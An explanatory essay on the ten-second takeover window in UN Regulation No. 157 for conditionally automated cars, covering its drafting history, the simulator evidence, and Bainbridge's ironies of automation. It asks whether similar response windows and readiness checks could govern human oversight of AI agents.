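# Mandated human response windows as a precedent for governing AI agents

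## How automated cars hand control back to a person

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film, but that person has to take over when the car meets a situation it cannot handle. Vehicle regulators have written rules for this handover. While the car drives itself, it must keep checking that the person is able to react. When it needs the person to take over, it must give a warning and keep driving for a minimum time, then bring itself to a stop if nobody reacts. Companies now face a similar problem with AI agents, software that carries out long tasks on its own and only occasionally needs a decision from a person. The rules for cars are a possible model for governing these agents.

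Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 68 mph in light traffic while the driver reads a magazine. A roadworks sign comes up, and the system cannot drive through roadworks, so it beeps and shows an alert on the display. The driver puts the magazine down, looks up, works out what is happening, takes the wheel and slows for the new speed limit. The UK Department for Transport's study *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) staged this scene in driving simulators, with 97 participants and a range of pastimes besides the magazine.

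The beep and the alert make up a *transition demand*, the system's request that the person take over (research papers mostly call it a "takeover request"). The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for such cars, lists road construction among the "unplanned events" that require a transition demand. These are events the system cannot know about in advance but will very likely encounter. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, and keep driving. If the driver does nothing, the car performs a *safe fallback*, which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre", and comes to a stop with its hazard lights on. Normally the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, and that minimum wait is the *response window*. At 68 mph, a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds.

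The response window is the same for every driver, but some drivers take longer than others to resume control. The time a particular driver takes is the *takeover time*. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, measure it from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake past 10% of its range. Some researchers measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later endpoint because getting hands to the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one. The *time budget* is the time the system gives the driver to take over, and they propose setting it at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

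Suppose a driver needs seven seconds to take over and the car detects the roadworks early enough to allow twelve. The takeover time is seven seconds, the time budget is twelve, and the buffer is five. The car complies with a ten-second response window. It would still comply if the driver needed fourteen seconds, but it would then start braking to a halt before the driver was ready.

### Who is on call

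The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts it into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level depends on what the person has to do, which can vary a lot even at the same roadworks.

In *assisted driving*, at Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the person supervises constantly. A current example is Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews as a "Level 2++" system. However capable the system is, the driver should already be looking at the roadworks sign and should brake without waiting for a beep. A separate regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers assisted driving.

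The magazine example is Level 3, or *conditional automation*. The system does all the driving in set conditions, and the person need not watch the road but must take over on request. In SAE International's one-page public chart (2021), the person's duty at this level is simply to drive when the feature requests it. Many respondents to a British government consultation wanted the person to keep watching the road anyway. According to the Department for Transport, the country's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, decided against requiring this because it would leave self-driving with little appeal.

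In *driverless operation*, at Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to drive. In SAE International's example, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks and signals to a person in a remote office that it cannot get past. That person draws a new path, and the car drives it. The remote helper advises the car but never takes the controls, so a slow answer may delay the trip and perhaps the traffic behind, but nobody has to take over a moving car. The system may also offer the controls to a passenger, who is free to ignore the offer.

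Only conditional automation (Level 3) needs a response window, because its driver may look away but still has to take over at short notice. The window gives the driver time to start driving again. A supervising driver is already supposed to be following events, and a driverless car can stop safely without help.

SAE's levels do not guarantee any such time, because the standard is descriptive and not a regulation. In one of its Level 3 examples, the car slows and keeps driving for "several seconds" after a sensor fails. The standard sets no minimum, and the person is responsible for bringing the car to a safe stop if one is necessary. The UN regulation is interesting as a precedent because it sets a minimum time and makes the automatic stop compulsory.

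However, this precedent comes from a product that carmakers are scaling back. Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. Mercedes, which won the first approval for a production Level 3 car in Germany at the end of 2021, has dropped its system, Drive Pilot, from the new S-Class and revised EQS. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), Drive Pilot worked only up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on roads with high-definition maps. Mercedes is concentrating on assisted driving for now and expects to go straight to Level 4 after 2030. Both companies' stated reasons concern usefulness and demand, not failed handovers. But such a limited product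 cannot have produced much everyday experience of handovers at speed, so the case for the ten-second rule has to rely heavily on regulators' reasoning and on simulators.

### Able to respond, and actually looking

A driver reading a magazine is not watching the road but can still hear a beep, so that driver is available but inattentive. *Availability* means being present and able to respond to a transition demand, while *attentiveness* means watching the task and following it. SAE International compares the magazine reader to a person who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it. A driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back seat is neither available nor attentive.

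The UN regulation tests for the two conditions at different points. While the car is driving itself, the system must confirm that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Attentiveness matters at the handover. If the driver responds to the demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the system keeps control until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, or by braking with a hand on the wheel. Either kind of test can be called a *readiness check*. Some such check is necessary because people do not always play the role expected of them under the SAE levels.

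A driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. Psychologists call the fuller state *situation awareness*. The standard account, credited to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perception: the driver sees cones, a sign and a lorry in the next lane. The second is comprehension: the driver grasps that the lane is about to close and that this is why the car beeped. The third is projection: the driver anticipates what comes next, for example that the lorry will need room and the traffic ahead will brake. The Department for Transport study cites an experiment in which people caught the gist of a scene within a second. A driver could seize the wheel and hit the brakes in that time, but knowing whether to brake may take longer, so a fast takeover is only weak evidence that the driver took over well.

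### Bainbridge's irony

The driver has to rebuild this picture because the automation has made it unnecessary to keep one. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper that predates self-driving cars and is mainly about industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then often to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails, but an operator who spends the day watching gets worse at stepping in.

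Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert may take over as more of a beginner, just when the process is going wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before they took charge. The operator cannot solve this by watching harder. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

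Later writers often reduce these points to a single *irony of automation*, that better automation leaves the person less prepared to step in. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Three decades later, a follow-up, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

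A response window gives a driver time to work out what is happening on the road, but it cannot restore a skill that has weakened over months of not driving. The time needed also depends heavily on the task. A driver may need only seconds, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators wanted a quarter of an hour or more, so the ten-second figure applies only to motorway driving.

Bainbridge also explained when a fallback can replace the person. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. When failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A car on a motorway falls between an industrial plant and an aircraft, because it can stop,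 but stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

The paper also contains a warning for readiness checks. One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them log instrument readings, but people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

### The same problem in an office

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Suppose an employee at a wholesale company asks one to find duplicate records in the customer database, merge them and delete what is left over. After merging a few thousand entries, the agent reaches a group of accounts that look like duplicates but have separate unpaid invoices, and it messages the employee for permission to merge them. She is the agent's *overseer*, the person responsible for monitoring, approving or stopping it, but she started the job an hour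 ago and has been on the phone to a supplier ever since.

She is in much the same position as the driver with the magazine. Clicking "approve" is the quick answer, but to answer well she has to see what the agent has already changed, understand why these accounts differ from the earlier ones, and foresee how a merger would affect next month's bills.

The *default on silence* is what the agent does if she does not answer at all. It could stop and wait, or carry on with other parts of the job. It could also have announced that the merger would run at three o'clock unless she cancelled it. This last option gives her a *veto window*, and the action goes ahead if she stays silent. That reverses the rule for cars, which stop when the driver does not respond.

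Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony already applies to agents. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, with her own work to finish, and the agent produces intermediate steps faster than she can meaningfully review them. Frequent permission requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is indirect or early, including studies of people using chatbots and developers' own accounts of supervising coding agents. Still, the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described, and it is not specific to control rooms.

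The fallback is harder to carry over to AI agents. Most people can picture the danger of a car stopped in its lane, but a database job that halts midway might be harmless, or it might leave a few hundred invoices assigned to the wrong customers until somebody complains. Unless the company has arranged a check, the agent also sends its message whether or not the employee is at her desk. Could a rule that guarantees people time to respond, and checks that they are ready, work for agents like this one?

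## UN Regulation No. 157 and its ten-second minimum

The ten-second wait works only because of the duties that come before and after it. The regulation covers a single product, the *Automated Lane Keeping System* (ALKS), which keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed for long periods without driver input. The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways. The UN Economic Commission for Europe approved the first version of the regulation in June 2020, with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a stop.

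These duties fall on the manufacturer. To get a car approved, it must use documents, track tests and drives on public roads to show a testing body that the car does what the regulation requires. Each country sets its own rules about what drivers may do while the system is on.

### When the car has to ask

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to give control back to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. How early the system issues the demand to take over depends on the cause.

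A *planned event* is one the system knows about beforehand, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The system must issue the transition demand early enough that, if the driver never reacts, the car will complete its minimum risk manoeuvre and stop before it reaches that point.

The car cannot time its demand in advance for an event it does not know about, so it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, however near or far the event is. The regulation's examples of such unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The car must also issue a demand immediately if it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements. A general requirement is that the demand leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, so a manufacturer cannot assume that ten seconds is always enough.

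Drivers can trigger a transition demand by pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator, if the input is strong enough to rule out an accidental touch. Leaving the seat or unbuckling the belt also triggers one.

The ten-second minimum only helps if the car can detect when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle. If it does not detect that the lane markings have disappeared, for example, it will not issue a transition demand.

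### Ten seconds of driving, then a stop

Suppose the driver with the magazine is travelling at 130 km/h when the car detects roadworks. The car immediately gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film playing on the car's built-in screen stops, but this requirement doesn't cover magazines or phones. The car also has to operate things like the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see out when taking over.

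Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and must still stay in its lane, keep its distance from the vehicle in front and obey traffic rules. It may slow down for safety, but with one small exception at very low speeds, it must not stop unless traffic or an obstacle forces it to.

The warning must escalate within four seconds. From then until the demand ends, it must include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat, whenever the car is moving. The driver can take over at any point, and the car must not then switch automatically to an assistance mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, presumably because the driver could be unsure how much of the driving the car was still doing. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

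If the driver has not responded, the car must begin its minimum risk manoeuvre, at the "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The regulation sets no general deadline for starting the manoeuvre, so a manufacturer could build a car that keeps driving for twenty seconds before braking, as long as it stops before any planned event.

Ten seconds is the minimum time the machine must keep driving, rather than a deadline for the driver. The driver in the earlier example, who needs fourteen seconds to take over, breaks no rule in the regulation. By then the car may have been braking for four seconds and have slowed to about 72 km/h, with its hazard lights flashing, but the driver can still take control until it stops.

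Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records that the British transport minister, Lord Davies of Gower, corrected the same misreading in January 2024. He told the House of Lords that the car would not force manual control on the driver when the time ran out. Under the British bill, legal responsibility would pass to the driver at that moment, but the car would still have to stop safely. A country can therefore make the end of the window a deadline for blame, even though the car's duties continue past it.

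Under the United Nations regulation, the car aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during the stop, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It must head for the stopping place with the least risk in the circumstances. That might be the hard shoulder, if the car can change lanes and the traffic allows it. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane. It normally waits three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before changing lanes, which gives the traffic behind some notice.

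Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on and the car will not move again without the driver. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted. This is a penalty for ignoring a demand, but a mild one compared with the risk of sitting still on a motorway.

### How much road this takes

The regulation gives no distance for planned events, but one follows from its numbers. If the car holds a steady speed *v* for the ten seconds and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it travels 10*v* before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. The braking takes *v*/*a* seconds.

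At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres and nine seconds. A car approaching its exit at that speed therefore has to issue the demand about 524 metres ahead, 19 seconds before it would come to rest. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the totals are about 201 metres and 14 seconds.

Four metres per second squared is the most the car should normally aim for, and a manufacturer may well prefer gentler braking. Halving the rate makes a big difference at motorway speed:

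| Speed | Braking rate | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 4 m/s² | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 60 km/h | 2 m/s² | 167 m | 69 m | 236 m | 18 s |
| 130 km/h | 4 m/s² | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |
| 130 km/h | 2 m/s² | 361 m | 326 m | 687 m | 28 s |

A car that slows down during the ten seconds needs less road than this, and the regulation permits that.

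The ten-second minimum applied when the speed limit was 60 km/h, and it stayed the same when the limit rose to 130 km/h. This makes sense if the window is meant to fit the person, since putting down a magazine and looking up takes about as long at either speed, though working out what the traffic is doing may take longer when everything is moving faster. The higher speed mostly makes the car's task harder, because it must drive unaided over more than twice the distance during the window and be able to change lanes during the fallback.

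A car can easily give half a kilometre of notice before an exit, because it can read the exit's position from a map, but it cannot guarantee that much notice of a lorry that has broken down around a bend. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and first detects the lorry 200 metres ahead, it would reach the lorry in five and a half seconds, just over halfway through the ten-second response window.

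The system must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. This requirement does as much for safety as the ten-second minimum, because avoiding the crash then does not depend on how quickly the driver reacts. The driver deals with what comes afterwards, such as getting round the stopped vehicle.

### When there is no time to ask

The United Nations regulation gives the driver no role in the most urgent cases. It defines an *imminent collision risk* as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent about 130 metres away, or 3.6 seconds before impact at a steady speed. At 60 km/h, it becomes imminent at 28 metres, or 1.7 seconds.

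The car must then carry out an *emergency manoeuvre*. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to full braking power, and may also swerve. It may cross into another lane only if its sensors cover enough of the surroundings, if swerving is at least as safe as braking, and if no other driver is forced to brake harder than they can manage. Once the danger has passed, the system keeps driving. The system need not issue a transition demand at any stage, and the driver may learn about the manoeuvre from a visual signal while it is happening.

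The system can also limit the driver's control. If the driver tries to switch it off during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the shutdown until the risk of collision has gone. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause a collision. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can always override the system, but the detailed provisions qualify this for the few seconds when a startled driver could do the most harm.

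The other exception is a severe failure of the car or its driving system, which allows the car to start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. A *severe vehicle failure* is one that would also hamper a human driver, such as brake failure, loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A *severe ALKS failure* is a very unlikely failure that affects the driving system, such as the failure of an electronic control unit. The loss of one sensor does not count unless something else makes it worse. Even after a severe failure, the car must aim to enable a safe handover.

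A manufacturer could avoid the ten-second rule if it were free to call any fault severe, so the regulation requires it to declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop. The manufacturer must also build a car that can lose a sensor and still drive safely for ten seconds before stopping, which makes the response window partly a requirement for redundancy.

The window covers the remaining situations in the middle, where the car can still drive competently for a little while but will soon face conditions it can't handle. These are also the situations in which a person can help and has enough time to do so.

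### Four seconds in 2015

The drafters did not start with a ten-second minimum. In November 2015, a UN working group of national experts and industry representatives was discussing "automatically commanded steering functions", an earlier category of automated steering covered by Regulation No. 79. The experts wanted to know how long a driver needs to resume steering by hand.

Japan presented an experiment by its vehicle safety laboratory, NTSEL, which timed how long drivers in a motorway simulator took to return to manual steering in various traffic situations. The session notes in *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015), from the online vehicle rulemaking archive GlobalAutoRegs, suggest that some of the drivers came from the national delegations. The German expert called the test very realistic because some of the drivers had been very drowsy, which the note-taker attributed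 to jet lag.

The Dutch expert was less impressed, because the participants had known that something would happen and their times therefore looked more like a minimum. This is a serious objection to using the results to set a minimum response window, which has to be long enough for slow and unsuspecting drivers.

The Swedish expert also pointed out that in one comparison drivers had responded faster without a warning than with one. Japan attributed this to drivers relaxing more when they expect the system to warn them. If so, expecting a warning slows drivers' responses and offsets some of the time the warning gives them. This is close to Bainbridge's irony, and it would apply to any system whose users are told they need not watch because it will alert them.

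Japan proposed a range of two to four seconds, depending on circumstances such as whether the car was on a straight road, in a curve, changing lanes or about to collide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015). The chair said in summary that two seconds should be the minimum and that four were appropriate. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the Swedish and Dutch experts worried the numbers were too low. OICA, the carmakers' international association, replied that four seconds should be enough and pointed to calculations in an SAE document.

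The group settled on four seconds for normal operation, with an immediate warning in emergencies. The Dutch expert said that four seconds was "already the minimum". But the chair, in a remark from the same notes that GlobalAutoRegs also reproduces, spoke about feasibility. He expected that four seconds "can be achieved" by the time the regulation came into force, and he seems to have meant that the cars could achieve it. To guarantee four seconds, a system has to anticipate trouble that far ahead or keep working for that long despite its own faults, which was apparently still difficult in 2015.

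GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA input concerning automated steering transition demand and minimum risk maneouvre provisions* (2015) summarises the delegates' discussion of an industry paper. They called a handover at the end of a suitable road "uncritical", because the car is working perfectly at that point, and considered sudden events and system failures critical. The later regulation keeps this distinction by treating planned events, unplanned events and failures separately. The rule's structure therefore has a visible rationale going back to 2015, which the ten-second minimum lacks.

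### From four to ten

By 2018 the working group was writing rules for conditional automation. The existing steering rules assumed a driver who stayed constantly engaged, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2018), which summarises a paper from carmakers and suppliers. Four seconds might be enough for that driver, but it is much less likely to be enough for someone reading a magazine.

In February 2017, Claims Journal reported a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. A drafter who knew of the study could not have expected ten seconds to be enough for everybody.

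The working group saw more research as it drafted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* lists the papers for the group's June 2018 session, including a study of Level 3 transitions and a Korean comparison of takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning. Japan submitted proposals on transition demands and driver availability for the same session, and the industry associations sent comments. In November 2018 the group drew up principles for the sections on driver availability, transition demands and fallback.

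By the end of January 2019 the group had reached consensus on the transition demand provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019) records no number of seconds and no argument for one. It does record a concern, noted by the chair of the parent working party, that the fallback manoeuvre should not automatically leave a car standing in a live traffic lane. In September 2019 the working party agreed that the car could change lanes as part of the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and in March 2020 the United Kingdom was still submitting proposals to allow this.

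GlobalAutoRegs' summaries and session extracts from 2018 to 2020 do not include a reason for choosing ten seconds or show when ten replaced four. The underlying papers may contain an explanation, most likely in a Japanese submission from November 2019 titled "ALKS requirements with justifications", which is listed among the United Nations documents for that year. The ten-second minimum was in the new regulation by August 2020, when the British government consulted the public on it.

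The four-second figure remains only as the deadline for escalating the warning. It may be left over from the 2015 agreement, with the old window becoming the first stage of the new one, but the summaries do not connect the two, so it may also be a coincidence.

No reason is stated for the ten-second minimum, but it was probably a compromise. Each extra second helps slower drivers, but it also requires the car to keep driving for another second with a failed sensor or in worsening weather. At 130 km/h, it means the car must give notice 36 metres earlier before an exit. The rule's drafters had to decide how many drivers could be too slow to respond in time and how much capability to require of the cars. Anyone copying the rule would need to make that trade-off again.

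### Too short, and also too long

The British government opened a call for evidence on automated lane keeping systems in August 2020. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) summarises the 186 responses, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations such as manufacturers, insurers, police forces and universities. Several respondents doubted that Level 3 automation was safe at all, arguing that ten seconds was too little time to expect a driver to resume control. They wanted the driver to monitor the system throughout.

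Asked whether ten seconds was "fast enough" for a car to hand over and still comply with the rules on responding to police and other enforcement vehicles, 44% of respondents answered no and 26% yes. This result is easy to misquote as a view on handovers in general. A respondent could answer no because the driver needed longer, or because the police could not wait that long.

Many respondents thought ten seconds too long, particularly if an officer was trying to warn of imminent danger, and a minority said the car should respond to enforcement vehicles as quickly as a human driver would. Several thought it too short, because the driver had to notice the signals and then act on them. A few of these suggested 12 to 20 seconds. Others expected drivers who were free to do other things to take 10 to 30 seconds to react, and then to drive poorly for a period after taking over. Many said the right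 time depended on the context.

These were opinions from people who chose to respond, so the percentages reveal little about how long drivers really need. The disagreement is more informative, because a single window cannot be both long enough for a distracted driver and short enough for an urgent police signal. The United Nations regulation partly avoids this problem by not relying on the driver for the urgent response. In its 2023 version, the car itself must obey the traffic rules on responding to emergency and enforcement vehicles, and an approaching emergency vehicle may also require a transition demand, so the car can react immediately and the driver can take over afterwards.

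Respondents to the consultation also raised concerns that no minimum length of time would resolve. Some feared that a demand could push the driver into an unsafe takeover. Others considered stopping in a live lane dangerous in itself. Several wanted the approval tests to account for disabled drivers, who might need more time than the demand allows. The regulation does not require a longer window for drivers who need one, although a manufacturer could offer it.

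### What the minister said in 2024

The fullest official defence of ten seconds in this record is a short letter written about three and a half years after the regulation was approved. During the committee stage of the Automated Vehicles Bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Randerson asked whether the government thought ten seconds was the right minimum. The minister replied two days later, on 12 January 2024, that research in several countries had informed the figure (Davies, 2024, *Automated Vehicles Bill Committee*). The drivers studied varied in experience and demographics, and were doing other things while the vehicle drove itself.

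The visible drafting history fits that description. Japan contributed a simulator study, and Korea compared takeover times across different groups and behaviours. In the Lords on 15 January, Davies answered an amendment from the Labour peer Lord Liddle that would have required a study of how people react to transition demands. According to Hansard, Davies said that much of the evidence on response times, particularly from simulators, underpinned the regulation. He also said that a considerable body of evidence already existed and that more projects were in development, including one on which activities a driver can safely do while the car is in control. Elsewhere in the Lords debates on the bill, Hansard records that one speaker questioned the ten-second figure for a driver who is busy with emails.

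Saying that research informed the number does little to justify it, however, because research also informed the four-second figure of 2015. A full justification would give the share of drivers who can take over competently within ten seconds, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable given that the car will stop for the others. Davies does neither. He also cites the benefits of international harmonisation, which are real for cars sold in many countries but would be the same if the common number were eight or twelve seconds.

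In the letter, Davies calls the ten seconds "a single international standard for a single specific use-case" and expects other uses of self-driving to need other minimum periods. The bill therefore required a period long enough for the person to prepare, regain situation awareness and assume control, and left the figure to be set separately for each kind of vehicle. This approach of defining what the person must have time to do before setting a number is a better candidate for borrowing than the ten seconds.

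It also means that experiments can determine, at least in part, what the number should be. Neither the letter nor the minister's speech names any study.

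## Experiments on how long drivers need

In January 2025, a year after the minister's letter, the Department for Transport published the simulator study that included the magazine scene. Its researchers examined which activities a driver can do in a self-driving car and still take over safely within ten seconds. Ninety-seven people took part, using simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and the researchers analysed data from 87 of them.

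Each participant made eight drives. In six of them, they watched a film on a phone mounted on the dashboard, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, solved a word search or Sudoku, sipped water, or pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls from a bag into a cup under the chin. In the other two, they sat in the driver's seat with no other task. Some drives ended at roadworks, where the driver had to slow down from 68 mph. Others ended when a traffic jam moving at 37 mph cleared and the driver had to speed up.

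The alert came after two to four minutes. Participants then had up to 30 seconds to take over, and their only instruction was to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. Nobody told them about the ten-second rule, or what to do with the magazine or the phone.

| Activity | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, UCL |
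|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 5.3 s | 4.6 s | 83% | 12% |
| Word search or Sudoku | 4.7 s | 4.4 s | 83% | 80% |
| "Popcorn" | 4.6 s | 4.0 s | 79% | 81% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.6 s | 4.3 s | 43% | 16% |
| Magazine | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 96% | 90% |
| Water | 3.9 s | 3.1 s | 88% | 88% |
| Nothing, roadworks | 3.6 s | 3.1 s | | |
| Nothing, congestion | 3.2 s | 3.1 s | | |

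Ten seconds looks generous compared with these averages, but some drivers took much longer. Having something to put down added about a second for most people, and the difference between roadworks and congestion was less than half a second. Individual times ranged from 0.7 seconds, for someone drinking water, to 24.4 seconds, for someone reading a magazine. A few people took as long as 15 seconds even with nothing to put down. The researchers could not tell whether the slow participants were carefully checking the road or were just slow, so a long takeover time isn't necessarily a bad sign.

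### How many drivers ten seconds covers

The researchers write that most participants took over within ten seconds. They give no percentage, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. According to Liang and colleagues, takeover times usually have a long right-hand tail, meaning that most cluster at the fast end and a few are far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

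The magazine readers at UCL had a mean takeover time *m* of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 3.39 seconds. The two parameters of the lognormal curve are then:

- σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1.613) = 0.478, so σ = 0.69
- μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 = 1.466 − 0.239 = 1.227

This curve has a median of e^μ, or 3.4 seconds. The measured median was 3.5 seconds, so the curve fits the middle of the data well. The share of drivers who take over within *T* seconds is Φ((ln *T* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten seconds, this is Φ(1.56), or 94%.

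| Response window | Estimated share of magazine readers who take over in time |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 59% |
| 7 s | 85% |
| 10 s | 94% |
| 15 s | 98% |
| 17 s | 99% |

The four seconds that experts agreed on in 2015 would have been too short for two in five drivers who were reading a magazine. Ten seconds is too short for about one in seventeen. Covering 99% of them would take 17 seconds, and at 130 km/h the car would have to drive itself 250 metres further than it would with a ten-second window.

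The estimate is least reliable in the tail of the curve, where a single very slow reader can shift it by a percentage point or two. It is also probably too favourable, because the researchers excluded trials in which the participant took more than 30 seconds or never took over. In at least some of the tests, the slow times tended to come from the same people whatever the activity. If that holds on real roads, a ten-second window will repeatedly be too short for certain drivers, who will then depend on the car's ability to stop safely.

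Several features of the study probably made people look faster than they would be on a motorway. Participants who had already heard seven alerts, each within four minutes of setting off, would have been expecting the eighth. The researchers also excluded people who wear glasses, some of whom would have to swap reading glasses for driving glasses before taking over. The two sites timed different things. UCL counted any use of the wheel or pedals as a takeover, while participants at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control. Only 24 of the 87 participants were at Loughborough, which makes its figures less reliable.

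Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers on a real road might respond faster because they hurry more, or slower because they check more carefully before taking over. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite road tests in which people responded faster than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. The British averages may therefore be about right, or even too slow, for practised drivers. This is less reassuring about the slowest drivers, whom a minimum window is mainly meant to protect.

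### Taking over with the game still running

Tetris players were the slowest group on average at both sites in the British study, although its summary describes phone users as quick to take over. Phone users stood out more for how few stopped what they were doing. At UCL, only 12% of Tetris players and 16% of film watchers fully stopped before driving.

The researchers counted Tetris players as having stopped only if they paused the game and placed the phone on the passenger seat. Many put the phone on the seat with the music still playing, then glanced back at it or tried again to turn it off while driving. Film watchers often tried to pause the film, gave up and took control anyway.

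A magazine reader can stop reading with one movement, but a phone user has to look at the screen and find the right button. Many phone users skipped this step, which kept their takeover times close to those of the magazine readers. Timing stopped when they touched the wheel or a pedal, even though they were still distracted. Under a rule that rewarded short takeover times, some of these handovers would count as good.

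At Loughborough, by contrast, 83% of Tetris players fully stopped playing. Having to say "Ready to drive" may have prompted them to deal with the phone first, though drivers there took about 0.7 seconds longer to take over than at UCL. This explanation is only a guess, because the sites differed in other ways and the requirement had much less effect on film watchers, of whom 43% stopped. Testing both takeover methods in the same simulator would settle the question inexpensively.

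Training may matter even more. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2020) that taught drivers to check, assess and then take over. After the alert, these drivers spent 1.8 seconds glancing back at their other activity, compared with 11.2 seconds for drivers who had only read an operating manual, a difference almost as long as the whole response window.

### Drivers who were looking down

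An American experiment appears at first to show that drivers need only five seconds, not ten. In *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues looked for the shortest window that would work for each driver. Their 40 drivers sorted emails on a phone while the car drove through a simulated traffic jam at 22 mph. Part of the drivers' pay depended on how well they sorted the emails, so that they would take the task seriously.

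Each driver had to take control twelve times, six times for a stopped vehicle and six times for roadworks. For each type of obstacle, the window started at 7.5 seconds. It became shorter after each success and longer after each failure, but never exceeded 7.5 seconds. The adjustment shrank from 1.6 seconds at first to 0.1 seconds by the last attempt. Success meant starting to brake or steer at least 4.6 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle, a threshold that came from a separate group who had been watching the road.

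Most drivers ended up with a window of 4.5 to 5 seconds. The possible reductions added up to only 3.1 seconds, so even a driver who succeeded every time would have finished at 4.4 seconds. Some of the drivers near this minimum could perhaps have managed with less time.

Gaspar and colleagues used video to check where each driver was looking as the handover began. Drivers who were looking up mostly succeeded, even with the shortest windows, but those looking down at the phone succeeded only about half the time overall. Their success rate was 82% with a window of 7 to 7.5 seconds and at most 65% with shorter windows.

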